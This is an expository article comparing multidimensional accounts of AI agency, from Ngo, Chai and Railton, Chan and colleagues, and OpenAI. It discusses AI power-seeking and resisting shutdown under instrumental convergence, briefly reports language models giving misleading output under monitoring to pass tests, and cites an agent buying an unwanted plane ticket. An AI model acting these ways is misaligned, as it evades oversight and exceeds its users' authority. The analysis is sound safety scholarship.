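# Multidimensional accounts of AI agency

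## Why writers on AI list dimensions of agency instead of defining it

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is, very roughly, a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and agency is the property that makes something an agent. Researchers have never agreed on what that property is. Many writers on AI safety and governance have therefore stopped looking for a single definition and instead list several features that a system can have to different degrees, such as planning or independence from human supervision. Each of these features is called a dimension and is scored separately.

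*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea that agency comes in degrees with two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their references, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and goes through the related work on the internet without further help. WebGPT, an early language model with access to the web, could already do this to some extent. The more agentic system plainly has more of something than the search engine does, but it is unclear what that something is.

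The most obvious difference is independence, since nobody intervenes between the request and the finished review. The user has also specified less, because nobody told the system which papers were relevant. The system has also pursued one aim through a long run of steps, each depending on earlier ones. These differences can occur separately. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but deny that they have agency.

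Because disciplines use the word "agency" in so many different ways, some writers on AI decline to define it as something a system either has or lacks. Instead, they name four characteristics, including goal-directedness and long-term planning, that tend to increase agency, especially in combination. The judgment that factory robots have no agency fits a little awkwardly with this view, because if agency only comes in degrees, they ought to have some.

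### Definitions by a single property

The least demanding definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's widely used AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Software qualifies because it can receive keystrokes and network packets as percepts and act by displaying something on a screen. An agent's behaviour is then a function that pairs every possible history of percepts with an action. Both the search engine and the automatic reviewer have such a function, so the definition doesn't distinguish them. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that a pocket calculator would count as an agent that chooses to display "4", and that describing it this way would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way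 to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Decision theory supplies a definition that sounds much stricter: an agent is a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome o. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Defining an agent as something that takes whichever action has the highest value excludes almost nothing, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. One can define a utility function over complete histories that gives 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises this function perfectly, and a similar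 function exists for anything else that behaves.

Requiring that the behaviour be the only optimal one does not exclude such cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that for any deterministic policy (a rule that fixes one action for each situation), some pairing of a goal with an environment makes that policy uniquely optimal. A goal that becomes impossible to achieve after any departure from the policy is enough. A randomised policy, however, cannot be uniquely optimal, because a mixture of deterministic policies is optimal only if the policies in the mixture are optimal too.

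The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds this definition and the next two insufficient, and he objects to this one on these grounds. If practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that a future AI system is a maximiser doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

Grace disputes part of this, arguing that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on what an observer can infer from its movements. Two cars might both be parked, one because the couple inside are happy to sit there and the other because the couple inside cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the quarrel is over. The reply seems right, but it defends the definition by changing it. Whether a system is a maximiser now depends partly on its internal workings, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the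 question.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the observer instead, asking in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. In principle one could trace the physics of its circuits or follow its program step by step, but with the best machines neither is practical, even for their designers. An opponent does better to work out the most rational move, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. An intentional system is one whose behaviour this method predicts.

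Here too the worry is that everything qualifies. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answers that the prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often predicts behaviour that no other practical method can, and Dennett holds that whether it does so is an objective fact about the system.

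Ngo objects that the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows which goals the system is likely to have. Dennett's own method supports this objection, since it requires the observer to attribute the desires that the system ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food and comfort. Dennett thought one could estimate the goals even of strange creatures on a distant planet, provided that natural selection had shaped them. It is much less clear how to estimate the goals of a neural network with a trillion parameters.

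Inferring a network's goal from its training objective is unsafe, though a defender of Dennett's stance might do so on the grounds that training shapes a network much as selection shapes an animal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Suppose a system learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and the training doesn't distinguish between them. Still, Ngo's objection counts more against the stance as a working method than as an account of what agency is, because a system could be predictable in Dennett's way before anybody had found the goals that make it so.

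Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal process, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They are defining "optimizer", not "agent", but Ngo treats the definition as a candidate account of what it is for a system to have goals. The definition excludes trivial cases such as a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and we can always describe it as optimizing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it runs no search, since the search took place earlier, when a person designed it.

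Ngo objects that "explicit representation" is obscure, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Ngo also objects that the definition fails to separate planners from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Hubinger and colleagues want it to cover both, because they study what happens when one optimizer, the training procedure, produces another. The breadth is harmless for that purpose, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the automatic reviewer has that the search engine lacks. A search engine arguably satisfies the definition already, since it looks through a large collection for the items that score highest on a measure of relevance.

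The systems in these cases seem to lack some further ability, such as planning far ahead, considering a wide range of options, or holding to one aim. Ngo's own proposal lists six such abilities, each a matter of degree.

### A disagreement from the 1990s

None of this began with language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, report a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers on AI. They distinguished two uses of the word. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

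- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not merely respond.

A fairly ordinary software process can meet all four. The stronger notion adds concepts that people usually apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and some researchers also included emotion. The survey also mentions mobility, truthfulness, benevolence and rationality as attributes that some authors had attributed to agents.

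Wooldridge and Jennings thought the disagreement need not matter much as long as people were building useful things, but they warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that much the same confusion now hinders research and policy. Her evidence includes two papers from one AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions; in the other, they are systems that learn games such as hide and seek by trial and error. Benchmarks for agents also test different things, depending on what their makers took an agent to be.

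Bent also credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first discussion of agenthood as a spectrum, which is generous, since they describe two sets of properties, one containing the other, and do not grade any of them. Grading came later. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), for example, keeps autonomy, reactivity and pro-activeness almost unchanged but treats agency as a continuum. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, complain that the field kept the weak notion of agency and dropped the strong one, and that autonomy and goal-directedness do not capture the whole concept. They add that autonomy is not a single scale either, since a robot may manage by itself on a factory floor but fail in a crowded public space.

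### One property, joint conditions or graded dimensions

A writer can still define agency as a single property and treat it as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical measure of how goal-directed a policy is with respect to a given utility function. Roughly, the measure is how unlikely the policy's performance on that function is to be accidental, so a policy that does as badly as possible can score as high as one that does as well as possible. Treating agency as a matter of degree is therefore separate from dividing it into several properties, although writers who favour lists tend to do both.

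Another option is to require several conditions together. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) names five elements, each of which a system must have at least in partial form:

- standing intent;
- perception of its situation;
- appraisal of what is significant;
- selection under constraints;
- feedback with revision.

A system that lacks any of them may react, execute or optimise, but it is not an agent in the paper's sense.

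Unlike a definition, a list of graded dimensions, such as Chan and colleagues use, does not exclude a system for lacking a single property. On such a list, the search engine is less agentic than the automatic reviewer but is not excluded.

In practice writers combine these. Bent sets three minimum conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent, then grades those that do on five dimensions. Wilson and colleagues propose three criteria: action grounded in beliefs and desires, action that follows rationally from a model of the world, and action that an observer can trace to those internal states. But they sort simulated agents into zero, intermediate and high agency using only empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can influence what it expects to observe.

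*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) explains that philosophers standardly define agency as the capacity to act intentionally and often tie intention to mental states, which makes the word awkward to apply to software. Some writers therefore prefer "agenticness", the degree to which an AI system shows the listed features of agents. Bent adopts the term explicitly to avoid the philosophical question.

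Listing dimensions instead of defining agency raises its own problems, because someone has to choose the dimensions and decide how to grade them. A system's separate scores on all the dimensions make up its agentic profile. Where the scores are levels, they usually form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, so the gap between levels 2 and 3 need not equal that between 3 and 4. This limits comparisons between profiles. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it dominates the other and ranks above it. In all other cases, a ranking needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one score or one order, and it is not obvious what would justify any particular rule.

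Separability is the claim that the dimensions can differ independently. It could hold in thought, in observed systems, or when someone deliberately changes one dimension. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that vary an AI system's autonomy in written scenarios while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. This is easy to do in a scenario, but it is less clear whether developers could raise a real system's autonomy without changing the other dimensions. The paper also uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, which in practice reduces a concept with several dimensions to one, because autonomy is the only dimension its scenarios change.

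Finally, a list of dimensions may be a cluster concept under a new name. A cluster concept applies when enough of the listed features are present, but no single feature is required. If so, the lists are still definitions of agency, only looser ones. The looseness would be easier to defend if the features formed a homeostatic property cluster, meaning that they tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. A close reading of the lists can show whether they have the form of a cluster concept, but finding out whether such a mechanism exists requires evidence about actual AI systems.

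## Lists of mental abilities, from self-awareness to flexibility

Ngo (2020) wrote the list of abilities in *AGI safety from first principles* to describe systems that have goals of their own, as opposed to systems that merely do well at objectives chosen by their designers or by natural selection. Insects can keep complex colonies running without understanding what the colony achieves, because evolution gave them suitable instincts. Ngo thought the image classifiers of the time, and probably AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, were similarly competent at their designers' objectives without understanding those objectives or how their actions served them.

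On his account, being goal-directed involves applying six abilities:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it decides which of those plans is best by considering the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods;
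- coherence: it is internally unified towards carrying out the single plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change and does not just continue the same patterns of behaviour.

Ngo treats each of these as a spectrum. He calls the list a good starting point, but neither precise nor complete. Because agency combines several abilities, an AI system could fall short of the maximum in many ways, and it could score very high on some abilities and very low on others.

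A system without self-awareness could still be highly intelligent. Ngo imagines an AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks (an artificial general intelligence, or AGI) but has learned only from abstract, third-person data. It might have a sophisticated model of the world that includes neither itself nor its outputs. An advanced enough language model or physics model could be like this. A published commentary on the post calls this plausible but adds that a system that learns by experimenting would keep encountering its own outputs and their consequences, so it would have a reason to model itself.

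A system can lack planning because it never uses the ability, or uses it only on a narrow range of plans. Ngo's example is myopic training, which tries to produce agents that look only a short way ahead. Another is a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "first solve this subproblem, then that one". A reader objected that such a system might still be goal-directed. Ngo agreed, but held that the restriction counts against goal-directedness. He said that people who only do what they have seen others do are also less goal-directed, because they plan in a restricted way. Two years later, in an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he doubted that a highly competent system could be myopic. He argued that such a system must have come under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and he had seen no explanation of how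 developers could apply that pressure without making the system pursue long-term goals.

Ngo uses "consequentialism" more broadly than moral philosophers do, to cover any agent whose preferences among actions depend mainly on what those actions lead to. Humans are only partly like this, because they often obey deontological constraints, which are rules that hold whatever the outcome, such as a rule against lying. One reader added that people also act out of habit, instinct and imitation. According to the commentary, a system might also learn to follow a rule because in some situations the rule works better than calculating consequences. Two systems could then refuse to lie in exactly the same circumstances, even though only one of them deserves a low score for consequentialism.

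An agent that scores low on scale cares only about small, nearby events and may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Training always takes place in small environments, so an AI system would have to acquire large-scale goals by generalising from small ones. Ngo thinks this is likely, because some people want to influence the world over centuries even though evolution never selected humans for that. When a reader asked what "sensitive" meant here, Ngo answered that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes must sometimes change what the agent does now. This is a low bar because, as the reader pointed out, it includes systems that look ahead only once as well as those that do so almost all the time.

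Ngo's main example of incoherence is internal conflict, as when a person's impulses go against their considered aims. Another example is goals that change a lot over time. He doesn't require an agent to keep one goal forever, only for more than a few minutes, but the whole system has to be working towards it.

Inflexible agents might arise wherever an initial plan is usually good enough. They could show what Ngo calls sphexish behaviour, after the digger wasp *Sphex*, which supposedly inspects its nest again each time someone moves its prey. He also describes a group of AI systems that work out a plan together, so that any one of them can carry it out but none can rethink it very well.

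The post gives no rule for combining the six scores into an overall judgement. In the comments, though, Ngo says that people should categorise a system as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the criteria.

He applies the list to a few cases. A calculator probably has none of the abilities. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers according to congestion, and may have the others slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. A question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism and still work.

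The commentary disputes the question-answerer example, because a good question-answerer asked what a company should do over the next ten years would have to plan on the company's behalf. The definition of planning doesn't settle this, since it refers to possible sequences of behaviour without specifying whose. If the behaviour must be the system's own, a machine that drafts brilliant strategies for other people scores low on planning. That sounds odd, but it is probably what Ngo needs, because he wants to know what the machine itself will do.

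### Which systems would seek power

Ngo wrote the list for an argument about whether AI systems might take power from humans. The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better if it survives, gathers resources, develops technology and improves itself. An AI system might therefore seek power only because power helps it achieve some other goal.

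According to Ngo, this conclusion holds only for agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from that much power, and which identify the intermediate goals and pursue them even when doing so leads to extreme results. The six abilities are what an agent needs to do this. An agent that never considers long or unusual plans won't find the one that begins with acquiring a data centre. An agent that finds that plan has a reason to choose it only if it judges plans by their outcomes and cares about outcomes big enough to need a data centre. To protect itself from shutdown, it needs some grasp that it exists and can be shut down. Coherence and flexibility matter later, when the plan takes a long time and people resist it. Ngo doesn't assign the abilities to steps in this way, but he says that an AGI with all six would be capable of seeking influence as a means to other ends.

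Ngo adds that the content of an AI's goals matters too, because an AI able to seek power may not be inclined to. A highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence. A system with few of the six abilities might seek power because power is its final goal, and humans might hand power to a system that never aimed at it. The commentary doubts the first case, because an AI that wanted to be subordinate might try to bring about a world in which its subordination was certain, and that could take a good deal of influence. This objection has some force, but it works only if the AI treats subordination as an outcome to secure on a large scale rather than as a rule about how to behave now.

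A reader raised the same issue by asking about an AI that has the modest aim of settling the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, but converts the solar system into computers to do it. Ngo replied that this familiar story skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. If developers reward a system for solving mathematics problems, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it may have learned to solve problems by thinking about them rather than by any means possible. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if doing so somehow requires achieving world peace first. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name for what he had in mind, which depends on how the agent thinks about a goal as well as on the goal itself. The dangerous goals are those that the agent pursues regardless of the usual context.

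This concession makes the abilities harder to separate from the content of the goals, because scale seems to belong partly to each. Ngo needs them to be separate, since he says that both matter. Another reader thought the two ways of pursuing the Riemann hypothesis differed in agency, not in goals, because the system that takes over the galaxy considers more varied and ambitious plans. Ngo's talk of agents that "only care about small-scale events" suggests the opposite, since what an agent cares about is a matter of its goals.

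### Whether training produces these abilities

Ngo gives arguments both for and against expecting developers to end up with highly agentic AGI. He thinks that intelligence makes the six abilities easier to acquire, but that they emerge only if training selects for them.

In support, Ngo cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills that seem hardest to humans are often easiest for AI, and the reverse. Scientific research may be easier to build into a machine than goals and desires, which are much older features of animal minds. Humans tend to see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked because evolution selected their ancestors for acting. A system trained mainly to answer questions might never develop that link. Ngo compares such a system to the human visual system, which does useful work without being particularly goal-directed. He can imagine language models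 that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six abilities.

On the other side, human intelligence developed through the need to pursue goals in an open-ended environment. Developers might train AI in a similar way, using a rich simulated world where agents that think further ahead will generally do better. Competition would add to the pressure, because each agent would gain from considering more plans over a longer period than its rivals. Economic incentives will also lead researchers to favour training methods that produce agents, since an assistant that has the goal of helping people understand the world may be more useful than one that only answers accurately. A system able to modify itself would also have a reason to become more agentic, since that would help it achieve its goals. Ngo thought most safety researchers would prefer to build the less agentic systems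 first and use them to help align the more agentic ones.

His remarks on language models date from September 2020. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes later systems. Early versions of ChatGPT answered questions and wrote poems on command but only reacted to prompts, which is close to what Ngo had imagined. Agents built on GPT-4 could also look for missing information, use tools and plan. An agent asked to get a cinema ticket might check the listings and reviews, consider what its user has liked before and buy the ticket without further prompting. Coding agents such as Claude Code are now in commercial use, and most modern agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. People still specify most of these systems' end goals, and the systems work out the sub-goals and plans.

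Of the abilities on Ngo's list, these agents clearly have more planning and flexibility than the models he was describing. They also show signs of self-awareness. Chai and Railton mention language models that responded to monitoring by producing misleading information, which helped them seem to pass tests. This would be hard for a model that didn't include itself in its picture of the world, although training could also have rewarded the behaviour without any such understanding. The evidence on scale is weaker, because when a user gives an agent its end goal, the agent's behaviour reveals little about how far its own concerns extend.

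The history fits both halves of Ngo's argument fairly well. Learning to predict text produced capable question-answerers with little agency, and developers then added agency amid intense commercial competition. But his emphasis on selection during training captures only part of how they did it, because many agents combine a language model with other components. The commentary had warned about this, with the example of an ordinary stock-trading program that consults a superintelligent question-answerer before each trade. Together the two could be a formidable agent even if the question-answerer is not an agent itself. Ngo's framework allows for this, since he says that the abilities need not all belong to a single neural network, but the example makes a non-agentic model less reassuring than it might otherwise be.

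It is also unclear how closely the abilities go together. Filan describes them as sliders and contrasts this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI threatens human survival, expects advanced AI to shape the world coherently towards simple goals. Ngo told Filan that he largely agrees with Yudkowsky about extremely intelligent systems, but thinks the abilities may be less tightly linked in systems somewhat better than humans. He also pointed out that breeders have selected dogs for a long time, and that in some abstract sense this selection rewards a dog for taking over the world, yet dogs have no ambition to do so. An AI's motives may likewise be hard to predict from the most extreme behaviour its training would reward.

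### Seven capacities that build on one another

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, have a different purpose from Ngo's. They want to explain why agency matters for intelligence, and their answer is that acting is a way of learning, because the results of an action can contradict what the agent expected. They don't look for a canonical definition of agency. Instead they treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. A motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to a stimulus in one fixed way, has agency only in the most minimal sense. Beyond that level they list seven capacities:

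1. representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it;
2. goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a function that assigns values, and directing internal resources such as energy or thought towards them;
3. expectation: combining the first two capacities to assign expected values to the available behaviours;
4. decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour by its relative expected value or by other criteria;
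5. planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time in efficient pursuit of goals;
6. learning: detecting whether a situation or outcome matches expectations, and revising the expectations if it doesn't;
7. autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without external control or intervention.

A driverless taxi shows how the later items depend on the earlier ones. The taxi represents the road, its own speed and the turns it could take, and the passenger's destination gives it a goal. It uses these to work out which turn is worth most, and takes it. Planning combines many such choices into a route. If a road turns out slower than the taxi expected, it can revise its estimate for next time. Autonomy means it does all this without the passenger steering.

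If the capacities build on one another in this way, some combinations of scores are impossible. A system can't assign expected values to its behaviours if it doesn't represent any of them, or if it has no goals by which to value them. Autonomy requires the other capacities but adds no skill of its own, and Chai and Railton refer only to the first six when explaining how to tell which systems have some agency. Autonomy can still affect the other capacities, though. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and according to its developers it played better as they removed human input. Its independence gave it more unfiltered feedback to learn from.

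The step from expectation to learning is questionable. Expectation, the third capacity, concerns how good a behaviour is likely to be, but learning, the sixth, seems to need only a prediction of what will happen. An image classifier can correct its predictions against labelled photographs during training without valuing any behaviour. Either such a system lacks learning in Chai and Railton's sense, or learning doesn't depend on goals. They say that people don't typically consider image classifiers agents, because these systems take no actions beyond prediction and categorisation, but this doesn't settle how to score their learning.

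Chai and Railton's two low-scoring examples are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a coral reef to anchor itself. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering at random, periodically checks for dust and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided people keep its limitations in mind. A grain of sand in a current might trace the same path as the larva, but the best explanation of the larva's path is that it uses outside information and its own resources to accomplish something.

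The vacuum cleaner would score very low on Ngo's list. Its goals don't extend beyond the room, it has few plans to choose from, and the list omits learning and autonomy, where the machine does best. Chai and Railton's list omits scale and coherence. A vacuum cleaner that learned its map faster would gain agency on their list, but it would be no more likely to seek power. Neither list is wrong about the machine, because Chai and Railton chose capacities that help a system solve problems, which they regard as a functional kind, while Ngo chose abilities that make a system dangerous if it has the wrong goals.

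Both lists also omit emotion, which one of Ngo's readers considered a serious oversight because every agent known so far had evolved feelings. Chai and Railton include emotion among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, along with episodic memory, self-reflection and an understanding of other minds. They leave open whether artificial agents would need it to solve problems as generally as humans do.

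### Coherence and autonomy as relations

Coherence fits awkwardly on a list of abilities because it seems to be a relation among a system's parts or goals rather than something the system can do. A committee of excellent planners who want different things is incoherent even though no member lacks any skill, and replacing half of them with people who agree with the rest would make it coherent. Ngo says that coherence is most natural to think about in a collective. He argues that if developers train several AI systems mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be a goal-directed agent, even when no member is very agentic, and that competition during training would undermine that unity.

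The word "coherence" also covers both unity at a given moment and stability over time, and an agent can have one without the other. Someone who devotes everything to a new cause every month is unified but unstable, while a divided person may keep the same two conflicting aims for life. A single coherence score would not distinguish them, though the difference matters for Ngo's argument because a long plan to gain power depends more on stability than on enthusiasm.

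Autonomy raises a similar problem for Chai and Railton. When a company removes the safety driver from a driverless taxi, the taxi seems to become more autonomous, although nothing inside it has changed. They can reply that autonomy is a capacity, so the taxi already had it and only began to use it. In that case the score should describe what the taxi could do alone, not how closely anyone supervises it.

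### Consequentialism without planning

Ngo describes a consequentialist system as one that decides which of its plans is best, which seems to presuppose that it has plans. A reader asked whether consequentialism requires self-awareness and planning. Yet Ngo says that a question-answerer could lack either planning or consequentialism, as if the two were separate.

A system could plan without being consequentialist, for example by drawing up many plans and picking the one that best follows a rulebook. Consequentialism without planning is harder to imagine. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* mentions simple reinforcement learning agents, whose goal-directedness is implicit. They learn from rewards a policy π: S → A that maps each state S directly to an action A. Training may have favoured the policy because of its results, but a direct mapping doesn't require the agent to compare results when it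 acts. By Ngo's definition, such an agent would not be consequentialist, however well its behaviour served its goal.

An agent that looks one step ahead and picks the best immediate outcome is a clearer case, since it evaluates consequences with almost no planning. Chai and Railton put the evaluation of single behaviours before the planning of sequences, so a system can have the first without the second. Ngo's scores for consequentialism and planning can differ in the same way, but consequentialism requires options to compare.

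### Evidence from behaviour and from internal workings

To apply this distinction to a real system, we need to know whether the system compares outcomes or merely reacts. Ngo expects that an AGI will end up planning with an implicit model of the world even if its developers train it without one, and that its architecture will reveal very little about how it thinks. A network that looks like a direct mapping from states to actions might therefore be planning internally.

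Ngo deliberately defines the abilities by a system's cognition, not its behaviour. An agent with limited powers can be trying to achieve something and still choose badly, so its actions alone may not reveal its goal. But cognition is hard to examine directly. In 2022 he told Filan that he was rather pessimistic about interpreting neural networks. Researchers can read and change every artificial neuron, which nobody can do with a brain, but the architectures change every couple of years, and he couldn't see how interpretation would keep pace with the models' growth.

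Behavioural measures avoid this difficulty but have a narrower scope. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, for instance, does not separate planning from consequentialism. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and internal approaches. On one common view, having a goal causes the behaviour people associate with it, so detecting goal-directedness means looking for objectives that nobody has specified.

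A middle course is to change something and see how the system responds. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Such tests suit flexibility well, because an experimenter can block a system's planned route and see whether it finds another. They also suit scale, as Ngo explains it, because an experimenter can change an option's distant consequences, tell the system about them and see whether its choice changes. Consequentialism is harder to test, because a system that has learned a good enough rule will respond to many such changes exactly as a system that weighs outcomes would. The two may behave differently only in situations that nobody thought to try.

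## Lists built to anticipate harm and guide oversight

Ngo wanted to know what an AI system might try to do of its own accord. Regulators, and companies about to release a product, also need to know how much harm the system could cause and whether anyone could stop it. Chan and colleagues drew up their four characteristics with these questions in mind. They wanted to anticipate harms from systems not yet deployed, and wrote for researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability, who had already documented many harms from existing systems.

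Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to oppose the view that an algorithm is basically a set of instructions, so that developers fully control its behavior and anything unexpected is someone's mistake. They think a machine learning system can surprise its developers without containing a bug. Depending on its training, even an algorithm that only predicts what users will like may change their interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

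### Four characteristics of a delegate

Chan and colleagues define the four characteristics as follows:

- underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide, when they have not spelled out how;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
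- long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions far ahead, or both.

Much of this list comes from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), often towards distant goals (long-term planning). The principal does not tell the agent how to do the task (underspecification). An owner might tell a manager to cut costs, for example, without saying whether the manager may cancel the fire insurance. Problems arise because the two also have different information and incentives. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents. Goal-directedness has no separate place in the comparison, presumably because delegation already assumes that the agent can pursue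 a goal.

Two of the definitions are looser than their names suggest. Goal-directedness requires only that a system act as if it had an objective, so an observer could score it without looking inside the system. Ngo, by contrast, defines the abilities in his account by what goes on inside. Long-range prediction counts towards long-term planning, so a climate model that forecasts the next century would get some credit for planning even though it never chooses anything.

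Chan and colleagues deliberately left autonomy off the list. They say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three characteristics, so a single autonomy score would combine what they want to keep separate. They count a factory robot, for example, as autonomous but not as an agent, because its effects stay inside the factory.

How far a robot's effects spread matters for anticipating harm, but none of the four characteristics measures this. Directness of impact concerns only whether a human stands between an action and its effect, and a welding robot acts on a car body very directly. The robot would still score low overall because engineers specify its movements in detail and it does little or no planning.

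The example also depends on what "autonomous" means. Chan and colleagues quote a second definition, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, by which an agent is less autonomous the more it relies on what its designer knew rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that standard, an ordinary factory robot isn't very autonomous.

### Whether talk of AI agency excuses people

If a company can say that "the agent did it", it may seem less to blame. Some critics therefore call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and the often exploitative labour used to build these systems. Chan and colleagues share the concern but accept that AI systems can have agency. They argue that a system can gain agency without its makers losing any responsibility, just as employers can be liable for negligent hiring when their employees cause harm. They would also look beyond individual developers to the economic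 incentives and company cultures that shape what developers do. They add that people who rule out AI agency in advance will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

The hiring example supports them well. The employer is legally liable for their own carelessness, and the employee's being an agent is no defence. The example doesn't show that the public will keep blaming the right party, but a survey about fictional AI robots, cited by Chan and colleagues, offers a little evidence on that. Respondents tended to place moral responsibility on the developers.

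### OpenAI's definition of agenticness

OpenAI published its own list in 2023. In that white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide this into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only sort the same questions into "programming" and "law".
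- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system succeeds. They may span several domains, involve many people, last a long time or require several tools. A system that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. Automated customer service that follows fixed rules has less of it than a human representative, who can deal with a request nobody has made before.
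- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car that needs a driver all the time.

A user might ask such a system for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. It would work out the ingredients, find sellers and have everything delivered with a printed recipe. Shavit and colleagues also imagine a failure in which a user outside Japan asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the system buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate the shopping, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

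Because so many parties can prevent the harm, each can blame another. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Chan and colleagues point out that responsibility stays with humans, but this leaves open which humans are responsible. Shavit and colleagues try to answer that question in their white paper by proposing practices for each party.

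Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and having a body. They also call it conceptually distinct from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities. These last two distinctions are hard to reconcile with the four components. Goal complexity depends partly on the range of goals a system can achieve, and its example covers two professional fields. The board-game example also relies on added breadth. The components involve performance too, because a goal may include target levels of reliability and speed.

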